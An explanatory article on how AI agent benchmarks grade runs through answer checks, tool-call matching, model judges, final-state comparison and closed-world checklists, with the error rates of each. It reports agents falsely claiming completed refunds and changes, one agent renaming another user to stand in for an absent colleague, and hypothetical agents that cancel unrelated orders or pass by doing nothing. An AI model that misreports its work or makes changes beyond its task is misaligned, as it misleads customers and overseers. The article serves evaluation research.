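# Grading AI agents by checklists and state checks: how it works and where it fails

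## What can be graded: the answer, the actions or the resulting state

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools or operating software. Developers build agents for operational work, such as changing a booking, issuing a refund or closing a support ticket. They compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks, each with a rule for deciding whether an attempt succeeded.

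In operational work, the attempt takes place in an environment, a simulated copy of the system the agent would work in, such as an airline's reservation database or an office network. The environment's state is everything it stores at a given moment, such as records, files, messages and settings. The benchmark software also keeps a trajectory, the full record of the agent's messages, its tool calls and the replies it got. When the run ends, a program called a checker decides whether the attempt passed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent measures the model together with its scaffold, the software that manages the model's prompts, tools and turns.

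### A booking that never changed

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* introduces a system that runs agents against simulated business software and inspects the resulting records. In one example, a traveller asks a hotel-booking agent for a quiet room. The agent gets the booking reference, looks up the reservation and replies that it has added the request, but the booking's `special_requests` field in the hotel's database is still empty.

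The task starts with a booking that has no special requests and a support ticket with the status "open". To pass, the agent must leave the traveller's preference recorded on the booking and the ticket marked as solved, with the resolution "modification-completed". A second language model plays the traveller and gives the booking reference and preference details only when the agent asks. The agent can change records only through the task's tools, while the checker reads the database separately. Every attempt starts from a fresh copy of the same records, so changes from one run cannot affect the next.

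*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes the general form of a task graded by state checks. Each task has an initial state, a user's goal, a set of tools, a simulated user and a set of checks that the agent cannot see. After the conversation, the software extracts what changed and runs the checks on those changes. The team built 507 such tasks, and the best model they tested passed about two thirds of its attempts.

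### Four ways to grade the run

The simplest checker compares the agent's final answer with an expected one. This suits tasks that ask for an answer, such as looking up a fare. But Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) note in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that a test for an exact string can reject a correct answer that is worded differently. A test that looks for the expected string anywhere in the reply can accept a reply that negates it or lists every possibility.

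When the task is to change a record, the agent's final answer is only a report of the work and can be false. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, uses the term false success for runs in which the agent claims to have finished but the state of the environment contradicts the claim. In one example, an airline agent announces a refund of $686 that does not appear in the database. Advani examined 9,876 published runs on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, and sorted the failed runs by searching their closing messages for phrases that claim or disclaim completion. False success accounted for 45% of failed runs in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks. A little over a fifth of the runs in each of these domains failed, so roughly one run in ten ended in false success. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can also act on the system,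 false success accounted for only 3% of failures. Human labels agreed with this crude phrase-matching on 91.5% of a sample of 200.

A checker can instead compare the agent's tool calls with the benchmark's list of calls for one correct solution. For the quiet room, the listed calls might get the booking, get the customer's profile, modify the booking, then update the ticket. Microsoft presents this test as a mistake. An agent might look at the ticket first, skip the profile because the task does not need it, or repeat a lookup after a temporary error, and still end with the right records. *EnvFactory* (2026), a paper on training agents in synthetic environments, notes that two correct runs can also differ in a minor parameter, such as the maximum number of search results. Anthropic reports that agents regularly find valid approaches that a test's designers did not foresee.

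Matching the calls can also pass an agent that failed, because the expected sequence of calls does not guarantee that the intended change took place (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026, *Agent-Diff*). *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), an audit of tool-using benchmarks, found an extreme case. In one clinical benchmark, a tool returns a success message for each write to the patient records, although by design it writes nothing. The grader uses that message as evidence. The benchmark's success rate therefore measures only how often agents sent a request with the expected content.

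A third option is a model judge, a language model that reads the run and decides whether the agent did the task. A judge can accept many phrasings of the same message and needs no list of permitted routes. According to Anthropic, its verdicts can vary between readings, each one costs more than running a short program, and developers have to calibrate the judge against human graders. A judge that sees only the transcript also depends on the agent's account of events. Advani found that confident claims of success in the text raised judges' completion ratings by 0.27 to 0.36 points on a scale from 0 to 1, regardless of what had happened. The five judges were models from 2025 or earlier, so the effect may be larger or smaller for current ones.

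The remaining method is to inspect the resulting state. In the quiet-room task, a short program checks the booking's `special_requests` field for the preference, then checks the ticket's status and resolution. Neither the agent's closing message nor the order of its calls affects these checks. If the program also checks records other than the booking and ticket, it can catch side effects, which are changes the task did not call for, such as an edit to another guest's booking.

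State inspection can also miss failures. The hotel's agent should tell the traveller that a quiet room is subject to availability, but no database field records whether it did. ThinkingBox asks a model judge a narrow yes-or-no question about that one point and uses the program to check the records. The order of actions can matter too. Li and colleagues mention an agent that updates a record before collecting a required confirmation; a test of the final records alone could pass that run. Microsoft therefore keeps tool calls as evidence for tasks that require or prohibit a particular action. *EnvFactory* combines the two methods in one reward, with one part for matching the reference calls and another for reaching the right database state. An agent that reaches the right state by an unusual route can therefore still lose some of the reward.

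### Wrong passes and wrong fails

Any of these types of checker can give a wrong pass, where it passes a run that did not do the task (a false positive), or a wrong fail, where it fails a run that did (a false negative). A checker that accepts the hotel agent's closing message as proof gives a wrong pass, and one that requires the four calls in order gives a wrong fail when an agent opens the ticket first.

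Reading the state does not remove either error. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task on τ²-bench in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The run failed the test as written, although the engineers considered the result better for the customer. Whether this was a wrong fail depends on whether the task was to serve the customer or to apply the policy as its authors intended. Someone has to settle such questions before an error rate is meaningful.

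Let p be the true success rate, the share of runs that really did the task. Let f be the wrong-fail rate, the share of those successful runs that the checker fails, and let g be the wrong-pass rate, the share of unsuccessful runs that it passes. Then:

observed pass rate = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g

Suppose an agent does the task in 600 of 1,000 runs (p = 0.60), and the checker wrongly fails 10% of those runs (f = 0.10) and wrongly passes 5% of the rest (g = 0.05). The checker then passes 540 of the 600 successful runs and 20 of the 400 unsuccessful ones, for a score of 0.56, four points below the true rate. Eighty verdicts are wrong, but the score is off by only 40 runs because the 20 wrong passes offset 20 of the 60 wrong fails. A score close to the truth is therefore weak evidence that the individual verdicts are right.

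Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same relation for model judges, and nothing in the derivation requires the grader to be a model. They also work out when the score errs upwards and when downwards. The two errors balance at a true success rate of g/(f + g). Below that point the checker inflates the score, and above it the checker deflates it. With the error rates of the example the balance lies at one third:

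| True success rate | Observed pass rate | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.093 | 51% |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 10% |
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 4% |
| 0.90 | 0.815 | 1% |

On a benchmark that agents seldom solve, a wrong-pass rate of 5% is enough to nearly double the score and make most of the passes spurious. On one they usually solve, wrong fails cause most of the error in the score. The errors also make agents look more alike, because the measured difference between two agents is the true difference multiplied by 1 − f − g, here 0.85.

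If f and g are known, the true rate is p = (observed pass rate − g)/(1 − f − g). In the example, that gives 0.51/0.85 = 0.60. The epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. To use it, benchmark developers need a sample of runs whose true outcomes they have established by other means, and it must be large enough to estimate both error rates precisely.

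The correction also assumes that the error rates f and g hold for the agent under test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the correction can be badly wrong when the same error rates are used for two models. With one judge grading biology answers, 1 − f − g was about 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. In one of the paper's comparisons, the shared correction made the more accurate model look worse, with high apparent confidence.

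Fiedler studied model judges, but a state check can have the same weakness if one agent favours routes that the check's designers did not foresee. The agent from the example has a true success rate of 0.60. A rival with a true rate of 0.56 might work more conventionally, so that the checker wrongly fails only 2% of its successes. With the same wrong-pass rate of 5%, the rival would score 0.57 against the first agent's 0.56 and rank higher.

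### Task validity and outcome validity

A benchmark can measure the wrong thing even if its checker is perfect. Zhu and colleagues split the inference from score to ability into two steps. A positive verdict should correspond to success at the task, and success at the task should correspond to the ability the benchmark is meant to test.

A task has what Zhu and colleagues call task validity when an agent can do it if, and only if, the agent has the target ability. Shortcuts break this condition. Suppose a traveller asks for a change that the hotel's rules forbid, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that does nothing produces that outcome without having read the rules. Zhu and colleagues found this flaw in a widely used benchmark. Task validity also fails when a capable agent cannot succeed, for instance because a tool is faulty or because the checker requires something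 that isn't in the instructions. Anthropic gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, in which a task asks for a script without naming a location but the tests look for it in one particular place. Anthropic's engineers recommend writing a reference solution for every task and confirming that it passes, which would at least show that the task is possible.

The second link is outcome validity, which holds when a positive verdict means that the agent did the task. If the checker for the quiet-room task tested only that `special_requests` was no longer empty, an agent could pass by writing "high floor" in it. The wrong-pass and wrong-fail rates measure how far a checker falls short of outcome validity, but they don't measure task validity. In the forbidden-change case, the do-nothing agent counts as a true success, so correcting for f and g would not remove its undeserved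 credit.

### The kinds of evidence

Papers that introduce a benchmark describe what its checker tests and how its creators determined the correct outcome. These descriptions show which mistakes the checker could catch in principle, but the papers usually don't report a measured error rate. Re-scoring a fixed set of runs under another rule, such as giving credit for each condition met instead of all-or-nothing grading, shows how much of a reported score depends on the rule. Applying two graders to the same runs shows how often they disagree, but researchers need another source of truth to tell which one was right.

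Testers can also check a grader by giving it solutions they already know to be correct or flawed. The grader is wrong if it fails a correct solution or passes one with a missing step or an altered value. The resulting error rates apply to the errors the testers thought to plant, which may not be the ones agents make.

Audits of published results examine what agents actually did, and what an audit can estimate depends on which runs it samples. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) covers 150 runs from five benchmarks, all marked as failures by the original checkers, so it can find wrong fails but not wrong passes. Even for wrong fails, such a sample does not give f directly. In the worked example, the checker fails 440 runs, 60 of them wrongly, so an auditor who reads only failures would find errors in 14% of them, although f is 10%.

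Writing a checker for every task takes skilled labour, and some groups now use language models to do it. Trials can show whether these checkers give wrong verdicts more often than those written by people, provided there is a trustworthy answer to compare the verdicts with.

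## Comparing the final state with a reference state

The most direct way to grade an agent's work is to compare the whole database at the end of the run with the reference state, which is the database as it should be. Benchmark developers seldom write out the reference state by hand. Instead, they supply reference actions, a sequence of tool calls for one correct solution, and the checker runs those calls on a fresh copy of the starting data. The agent can make different calls as long as it leaves the same records.

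### How τ-bench builds a task

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to customer service. It has a retail domain, with 500 customers, 1,000 orders and 115 tasks, and an airline domain, with 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and 50 tasks. The agent can look up or change database records only by calling tools, which are short Python functions. The same call on the same data always has the same effect.

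The agent also receives a written policy. The tools enforce some of its rules, for example by returning an error if a payment method isn't in the customer's profile. The agent must follow the other rules without this enforcement. The airline's policy forbids changing the flights on a basic economy ticket, but the tool makes the change if the agent calls it. If the agent gives in to an insistent customer, the final database will differ from the reference state. When the right response is to refuse and do nothing else, the reference state is the starting data.

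A second language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent cannot see. One instruction describes Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The shop allows one return or one exchange per delivered order, so the only reference action is a call that returns the bottle. The agent must also tell her both amounts, 54.04 and 41.64.

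The score multiplies two tests, each worth 0 or 1:

r = r_action × r_output

The first factor, r_action, is 1 if the final database is identical to the reference state. The second, r_output, is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information. The checker searches the messages for substrings, so a reply that quoted $1,054.04 would match the search for 54.04. Many tasks require no particular information, so their score depends only on the final database.

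### One retail task from request to verdict

Another customer, Yusuf Rossi, has received order #W2378156. He wants to exchange a mechanical keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches, and an Apple HomeKit thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with RGB lighting, he will take one with no backlight. Yao and colleagues print the complete record of an attempt at this task by GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024.

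The agent first asks for an email address. The customer declines but gives a name and postcode, which the policy also accepts. The agent looks up the order and the keyboards. The RGB model is out of stock, but two other full-size clicky keyboards are available, one unlit and one with a white backlight. The customer chooses the unlit one and confirms. The agent then calls the exchange tool for the keyboard alone, and the tool changes the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested".

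Next the customer brings up the thermostat. The agent finds a suitable one, gets a confirmation and calls the tool again. This time the tool returns an error, because it accepts only orders with the status "delivered". This is why the policy requires agents to collect all the items before the call. The agent transfers the customer to a human, which ends the run.

The checker now restores the original data and carries out the one reference call, which exchanges both items together. It compares the result with the database the agent left. The two versions of the order agree on the status but differ in three other fields (the reference price difference follows from the listed prices):

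| Field of the order | After the agent's run | In the reference state |
|---|---|---|
| Status | exchange requested | exchange requested |
| Items to exchange | keyboard | keyboard, thermostat |
| New items | unlit clicky keyboard | unlit clicky keyboard, Google-compatible thermostat |
| Price difference | −$3.17 | −$16.63 |

The run scores 0, although the keyboard exchange was correct. A checker that tested only the order's status would have passed it.

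The customer's fallback preference affects the grading as well as the conversation. Without it, the keyboard with the white backlight would have been a reasonable choice, but a run that ended with that keyboard would have failed the comparison.

The agent can list the two items in either order, because the exchange tool sorts the item numbers before storing them. Like other tests of the final records, the comparison does not detect a missing confirmation, and Yao and colleagues note that a score of 1 may therefore not be sufficient for success. An agent could also skip the identity check and still reach the reference state, because looking up a customer changes no record.

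### What starts the grader

τ-bench compares the databases only when a run formally ends. This happens when the agent calls a tool that closes the conversation, such as the transfer to a human, or when the simulated customer replies with a special stop marker. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, describes what can go wrong. Some scaffolds send the customer one closing message and exit. The customer model usually does not answer that message with the marker, and the scaffold takes no further step, so the comparison never takes place. The software stores a score of zero, which looks the same as a failed task. On one public leaderboard this happened to about half the runs of a general-purpose scaffold.

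Replaying the reference actions can also muddle the record of what the agent did. τ-bench's grader runs them through the same function that carried out the agent's calls, and that function adds every action to one list. Unless the software saves the agent's actions before the replay or labels each entry, a later reader may mistake the grader's actions for the agent's.

### A customer who can change the state

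In technical support, the customer has to do part of the work, such as restarting a phone. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extended the earlier benchmark to cover this. Its telecom domain gives the simulated customer a phone with its own small database and 30 tools, half of which change something. The agent works on the company's records and has to talk the customer through the rest.

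In one task, the customer's phone shows "No Service" because the set-up has switched on airplane mode and dislodged the SIM card. In the reference actions, the customer switches airplane mode off and reseats the card. For this task, the checker calls one function to test whether the phone's service status is "connected", rather than comparing whole databases.

All telecom tasks use such assertions, which test whether the final state meets a stated condition. τ²-bench also supports the older database comparison and the search for required information. It can also have a model judge assess statements about the conversation, or check that every reference action occurred. Each task can use a different combination of these checks. In the airline and retail domains, a pass requires both the right database and the right information, according to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026).

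Assertions also let Barres and colleagues generate tasks with a program. They describe each fault by the functions that cause it, the tool calls that repair it and the assertions that hold once it is gone. Combining faults from 15 groups gives 2,285 tasks, from which they chose 114. For each combination, the program applies the faults and then the repairs, checking that the problem persists until the last repair and that all the assertions hold at the end. This guarantees that the task is solvable and that completing only part of the reference solution is not enough.

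A test that checks only whether the phone works accepts any successful repair, including ones the developers didn't think of. But it doesn't detect other changes the agent makes. The customer in the SIM-card task has three phone lines, and an agent that restored the signal but also needlessly enabled roaming on another line would pass. Comparing the whole database with the reference state would catch that change even if no one had anticipated it.

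### Checking selected records, files and settings

Other benchmarks also test chosen parts of the state. AppWorld, which Trivedi and colleagues introduced in 2024, simulates nine everyday applications, including Gmail, Amazon and the payment service Venmo. *ProST* (2025) describes AppWorld's 750 tasks, in which the agent writes code that calls the applications' functions about ten times on average. The simulated data fill 101 database tables with about 370,000 rows. For each task, the developers hand-wrote several assertions about the final database, and all of them must hold. The assertions can refer to any of the applications, which matters when a task moves information from one to another.

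*WorkArena* (Drouin, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on real software rather than a simulation. The agents use a web browser to work on ServiceNow, a commercial platform that companies use for IT support, personnel matters and similar work. The benchmark has 33 kinds of task, and filling in their templates with different values yields 19,912 instances. Each task has functions that set it up, validate the result and clean up afterwards. Another function solves the task automatically, which shows that the task can be done and helps the developers notice when a platform update has broken it.

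For the five kinds of form-filling task, the validation function queries the database for the entry the agent created and compares its values with the expected ones. For the nine kinds of catalogue-ordering task, it looks for the order and checks the items, amounts and specifications. These queries do not detect whether the agent also altered an older record. For the other 19 kinds, the function does not check a stored record in this way. It checks how the agent filtered or sorted a list in 12 of them, whether the agent reached the right page or logged in as the right user in two, and an answer the agent gave in five.

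A desktop computer's state is spread across files, browser data, program settings and open windows, so there is no single database to compare. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) runs agents on a virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software, with ordinary programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and the email program Thunderbird. The agent sees the screen and controls the mouse and keyboard. For each of the 369 tasks, a getter function fetches one piece of evidence from the machine and an evaluator function tests it. If the task is to delete Amazon's cookies, the getter fetches the browser's cookies and the evaluator checks whether any are Amazon's. For a spreadsheet task, the getter fetches the finished file and the evaluator checks the table in it.

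Before grading, the software may have to save an open file or reopen a program to get the evidence. The developers also needed reverse-engineering tools to decrypt Thunderbird's account information. The benchmark has 134 evaluation functions, and writing and examining the check for one task took about two hours on average.

OSWorld starts grading when the agent declares the task done or impossible, or runs out of steps. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, some because they ask for a feature that does not exist. The agent passes these by declaring them impossible, so the verdict depends on what it declares rather than on the state of the machine.

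### What exact comparison requires

Applying the reference actions in order to the starting state gives the reference state s*. If the agent's run ends in state s, an exact comparison passes the run when s = s*. The benchmark should test whether s belongs to G, the set of all acceptable end states. The two tests agree on every possible end state only if s* is the sole member of G.

The agent's actions and the reference actions must both start from s₀, so developers must be able to restore that state. τ-bench reloads its data, and OSWorld returns the virtual machine to a snapshot, a stored copy of its complete state. WorkArena runs on remote copies of ServiceNow, and *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out that these lack a deterministic reset or snapshots. The clean-up function can delete what a task is known to have created, but an agent may have changed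 something else. Comparing whole databases could therefore count changes left by one run against a later one. Checking only particular records is less prone to this error.

T must also account for everything that can change the state. If a background process or another user edits a record during the run, the final database differs from s* even if the agent made no mistakes. OSWorld includes tasks whose answers depend on changing outside data, such as a paper's citation count. For these, the getter fetches the value at grading time, which works as long as the value has not changed since the agent looked it up.

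The simulated customer can also affect the final state, even without tools, because the agent acts on what the customer requests and approves. Barres and colleagues had people review conversations for mistakes by the customer model. The reviewers found errors serious enough to prevent completion in 13% of airline conversations, 12% of retail ones and 6% of telecom ones. The researchers attribute the lower telecom rate to the phone's tools, which limit what the customer can do and tie its replies to the phone's actual condition.

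The hardest condition to meet is that the task has only one correct end state. Suppose a traveller will accept any of three flights at the same price, either of two payment cards and any of four aisle seats. There are 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 acceptable end states, and a checker that compares the final state with only one of them rejects the other 23.

Yao and colleagues wrote the customers' instructions so that only one outcome was possible. They drafted an instruction, ran an agent on it, removed any ambiguity they found in the result, and repeated the process. They also ran each retail task more than 40 times and inspected those that the agent rarely or never solved. Even so, unclear or mistyped instructions caused four of the 40 failures in a later sample. For τ²-bench, reviewers also looked for tasks with more than one solution, and the finished instructions can be very specific. One airline customer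 wants the same flight she took on 10 May, with an aisle and a middle seat together, no insurance, and payment from a single travel certificate. She will drop her companion from the booking if and only if the price exceeds $500.

Real customers often leave such choices open, so a benchmark that specifies them all tests less of an agent's judgement. When there are few acceptable results, developers can instead list them all. WorkArena does this for questions about a company's internal articles. If an article gives customer satisfaction as "8.5/10", for example, the checker also accepts "85%" and "8.5 out of 10". When the list would be too long, developers can state the conditions that every acceptable result must meet, as the telecom tasks do.

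### Differences that do not matter

Even when a task has one correct outcome, the final and reference databases can differ in irrelevant details, such as timestamps. The checker runs the reference actions at a different time from the agent's, so a tool that stored the actual time would give every new record a different value. Developers can fix the simulated clock or leave the time field out of the comparison, but leaving it out is risky when the time is part of the task, as it is for a meeting or a reminder.

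Identifiers that the system generates cause a similar problem. If the software picks booking numbers at random, the agent's booking and the reference booking will have different ones. Numbering bookings in sequence avoids this unless the agent creates a booking, cancels it and makes another, because the second booking then has a different number from the reference. To compare such records fairly, the checker has to match them by their other contents, then replace the agent's identifiers with the reference ones wherever else they appear, such as in the customer's list of bookings.

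Developers can design the tools to remove some differences. The exchange tool in τ-bench sorts its lists of items, as described above, and rounds the price difference to the cent so that tiny errors in computer arithmetic do not make equal amounts look different.

Free text is harder to compare, because two correct agents will rarely write the same sentence. This problem arises in *OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2027; released November 2026), a benchmark of 420 office administration tasks in areas such as finance, procurement and human resources. In one task, the agent must find the head of the design department, identify that person's main email account and switch on an out-of-office message. A language model drafted the requests, which are in Chinese, along with the reference calls, and people then reviewed both.

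OfficePrism's checker replays the agent's calls in a fresh environment and the reference calls in another, then compares the two resulting databases. In 104 tasks, the reference calls write free text. For these, the checker normalises 24 named text fields so that differences in wording do not count, and requires the rest of the data to match. A model judge then reads the agent's text. It rejects invented facts, omitted text, and text that serves the wrong purpose or leaves unclear what it refers to, but it allows differences in wording and detail. In about a quarter of the tasks, therefore, even the database part of the verdict depends on the model judge's output.

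A pass also requires a model judge to find that the whole interaction supports the expected outcome. Liu and colleagues tested 124 combinations of model, scaffold and tool interface. The pass rate for both checks together ranged from 22.6% to 76.4%, with a median of 67.9%. The pass rate for the database check alone never fell below 73.6%, while the rate for the judge's check fell as low as 24.8%. One likely reason is that in some tasks the user only asks for information. The reference state for these tasks is the unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes the database check.

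### The benchmarks in late 2026

Agents have improved since the first scores on the older benchmarks were published. In 2024, GPT-4o solved 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks and 35% of its airline tasks, and it solved under a quarter of the retail tasks in all eight attempts. The best agent on WorkArena scored 43%. The best agent on OSWorld scored 12%, while computer science students who had not seen the tasks scored 72%. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the new telecom tasks in τ²-bench. Most of the airline and retail runs that Advani later examined succeeded.

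The benchmarks have changed too. *WorkArena++* (2024) kept the validation functions, which return 0 or 1, and added two levels of harder tasks that combine several steps. OSWorld has a corrected edition, OSWorld-Verified, and a successor, OSWorld 2.0. A typical OSWorld 2.0 task takes a person about 1.6 hours, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*.

τ²-bench has gained a banking domain, and its official leaderboard had 17 submissions when Liu examined it in 2026. Its developers have also revised the grading. Release 1.0.0 changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks while leaving the database and the policy as they were, and release 1.0.1 corrected the grading of the banking tasks. An agent's score can therefore change between releases even if its recorded actions stay exactly the same.

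## Checklists whose items are tested against the state

When a task has too many acceptable end states to list, its developers can write a checklist of conditions that every good result must meet and test each one separately. The telecom tasks in τ²-bench work this way, with a few assertions about a phone. Office work tends to need longer checklists because one request can call for a changed record, a new file and a message to a colleague.

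### From a list in English to a program

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 175 tasks in a simulated software firm, each with a checklist. The firm has four internal websites: GitLab for code, ownCloud for documents, Plane for project management and RocketChat for messages. Language models play the agent's colleagues and answer its questions in the chat.

For each task, the developers wrote a list of checkpoints in English. Each checkpoint marks an intermediate stage of the work and is worth points according to its importance. The developers then turned the checkpoints into programs, mostly simple Python functions, that check files in the agent's workspace, the contents of the internal sites, or messages in the chat. Others use the trajectory, for example to determine which pages the agent opened.

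In one finance task, the agent fills in a section of a US tax form from the firm's accounts and wage records. Two of the questions are ambiguous, so the agent has to ask the finance director about them. The checklist gives five points for correct answers to all 16 questions and three for contacting the right director.

A project management task shows how a checklist locates a failure. The agent has to tidy up a sprint, which is a fixed period of planned work, and report on it. In the attempt that Xu and colleagues describe, it earned half the points:

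| Checkpoint | Points available | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Move unfinished issues to the next sprint | 2 | 2 |
| Notify the people responsible for them | 1 | 1 |
| Download the code and measure how much of it the tests cover | 2 | 1 |
| Share a summary report on ownCloud | 2 | 0 |
| Revise the report after the manager's feedback | 1 | 0 |

The agent downloaded the code but failed to run the coverage script, and it completed nothing after that. A comparison with one reference state would have shown only that the run failed.

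A short function cannot easily check whether a report is clear and complete, so in 51 of the tasks the checker can call a model judge, which compares the agent's work with a rubric or a reference output. The checker searches for keywords first and uses the judge as a fallback.

Twenty people spent about 3,000 hours creating the tasks, or roughly 17 hours per task. They had to supply screenshots showing that a successful attempt got full marks, and someone who had not worked on the task reviewed its point values. The screenshots show that the checker passes at least one correct way of doing the task, but not that it would reject a bad attempt. The project encouraged tests of the checking programs but did not require them.

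The published example checklists also test only for what should happen, not for anything else the agent did. This matters because agents sometimes improvise. In one run, an agent could not find the colleague it needed in the chat, so it changed another user's name to that colleague's.

### Recording every change

A checker can catch changes like this if it starts from a complete record of what the agent altered. Agent-Diff, a benchmark Pysklo and colleagues released in February 2026, checks 224 tasks this way. The agents work on copies of four commercial services: Slack (messages), Box (files), Linear (project tracking) and Google Calendar. They write short programs that send requests to the services' usual web addresses, and the benchmark software redirects these requests to the copies.

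Each copy stores its state in a database with one table for each kind of record, such as users, channels or messages. Every record has a primary key, a value that identifies it within its table. The software saves all the tables before the run and again afterwards. It then works out the state difference, which consists of three sets:

- **Added:** records whose key exists only after the run.
- **Deleted:** records whose key existed only before the run.
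- **Changed:** pairs of records with the same key but different contents.

Let B be a table before the run and A the same table afterwards. With keys(B) for the set of keys in B, the three sets are:

added = {x in A : key(x) is not in keys(B)}

deleted = {x in B : key(x) is not in keys(A)}

changed = {(x, x′) : x in B, x′ in A, key(x) = key(x′), x ≠ x′}

Pysklo and colleagues write the first two sets as A \ B and B \ A, the differences between whole tables. If the software compared complete rows this way, an edited record would count as added and deleted as well as changed. Comparing the keys instead keeps the three sets separate.

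The difference reflects the state at only two moments, so it omits changes the agent later reversed. If an agent posts a message to the wrong channel and then deletes it, the difference may be empty even though a real colleague could have read the message.

In the benchmark, each checklist item is an assertion that specifies a type of change, a table, conditions on the record's fields and an expected count. The checker counts the records in the state difference that match the type, table and conditions, and the item holds if this number equals the expected count.

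One Box task involves two copies of a text file about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis. The agent must delete the misfiled copy, read the other, and tag it "Latin_America" if it mentions Argentina. Two assertions could describe the result: one file was deleted from the root folder, and one file in the history folder was updated with the tag. The agent can search for the files in any way, but it would also pass if it guessed and added the tag without reading the remaining copy.

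### The closed-world rule

Assertions about wanted changes would miss unwanted ones, so Agent-Diff adds what Pysklo and colleagues call a closed-world invariant. Every change in the state difference must either match an assertion or affect only fields that the task's author has set the checker to ignore, such as the time of the last edit. Any other change is a side effect, which fails the task and removes any partial credit, even if all the assertions hold.

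If U is the set of changes that neither an assertion nor an ignored field explains, then:

pass = every assertion holds and U is empty

τ-bench would also catch an agent's changes to unrelated data because it compares whole databases, although Pysklo and colleagues say it lacks this check. The closed-world rule gives similar protection without fixing every detail of the wanted records. An assertion can accept a message in any wording or a meeting at any time within a range, while the rule still forbids a second meeting.

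This protection covers only changes recorded in the tables. Agent-Diff's copies leave out some internal effects of the real services, such as notifications, because the agent cannot observe them, although other people might. An agent that moves a meeting five times before finding the right time could send its guests five emails, but the final difference would show only one changed event. Copying confidential records outside the database would also leave no trace in the tables.

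The rule can also fail correct runs. For example, when an agent creates a Slack channel, the service adds one record for the channel and another that makes its creator a member. If the task's author writes an assertion for the channel but forgets the membership record, every correct run fails. Running a known solution would expose this mistake, but not a problem with a different valid route, such as one that leaves a harmless draft behind. Authors have to decide whether such leftovers matter and, if they do, should mention this in the agent's instruction.

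### One delivery, three runs

In an invented example, a worker at a furniture shop tells an agent, "Move delivery D-204 to Friday, refund its $12 delivery fee, and write to the customer to confirm both. Change nothing else." The shop's system lists D-204 for Wednesday 9 December 2026. The customer, C-17, has another open order, O-311.

The request becomes three assertions:

| Item | Type of change | Table | Field conditions | Expected count |
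|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery moved | Updated | Deliveries | Number is D-204; date is 11 December 2026; address is the original one | 1 |
| Fee refunded | Added | Refunds | Delivery is D-204; amount is $12.00 | 1 |
| Customer told | Added | Messages | Recipient is C-17; text contains "Friday" | 1 |

The author also tells the checker to ignore the time of the last edit. The assertions set no conditions on the number or creation time of the new refund and message, so those fields can have any value.

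The assertion includes a condition on the address, which the request does not mention, because the agent has permission to change this delivery record and could alter the address while changing the date. If the checker treats a record that matches an assertion as fully explained, it will miss that mistake unless the assertion also specifies the address. The same applies to any other field that should stay as it was.

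Suppose three agents attempt the task. The first does exactly what the worker asked. The second does the same but also cancels order O-311, perhaps because it belongs to the same customer. The third changes nothing and replies, "I've moved the delivery, refunded the fee and told the customer."

| | Correct run | Run that also cancels an order | Run that only claims success |
|---|---|---|---|
| State difference | D-204 updated; one refund and one message added | The same, plus O-311 changed from "open" to "cancelled" | Empty |
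| Delivery moved | Holds | Holds | Fails (0 records) |
| Fee refunded | Holds | Holds | Fails (0 records) |
| Customer told | Holds | Holds | Fails (0 records) |
| Unexplained changes | None | Order O-311 | None |
| Verdict | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Without the closed-world rule, the run that cancels an order would pass because it satisfies every item on the checklist. The agent that only claims success makes no unwanted changes, so the three assertions catch it and the rule doesn't.

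The checker also compares the number of matching records with the expected count. An agent that issues the $12 refund twice fails the refund item, because the checker finds two matching records. If the agent issues one refund of $12 and another of $5, it passes that item, but the $5 refund is an unexplained change. Two refunds of $6 would fail the item, although the customer gets the right amount. To accept them, the checklist's author would need to test the total refunded, which counting matching records cannot do.

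The message item is the weakest of the three. It accepts "We cannot deliver on Friday" and rejects "Your delivery will arrive on 11 December", and it does not test whether the message mentions the refund. An agent that told the customer about a Friday delivery without moving the delivery would also get credit, even though it had misled the customer. A better checklist would still test the recipient, but have a model judge check whether the message correctly confirms both changes.

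### Matching the checker to the task

The delivery task needs a program to check the records and a judge to assess the message. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MobilePA-Bench*, instead chose one main type of checker for each of their 1,705 tasks on a simulated phone. They fixed the choice while annotating the tasks, before they tested any models:

| Type of task | What the checker examines |
|---|---|
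| An operation that calls for particular tool calls | The tools, their arguments and any required order |
| A change that the agent can make by several valid routes | The changes in the phone's database |
| A clarification, a recommendation or a handover to another agent | The agent's behaviour, against a rubric for the task |

When a verdict depends on model judges, two judges must both approve the run. Fixing the type of evidence in advance prevents anyone from choosing evidence that favours a particular model, and makes failures easier to classify.

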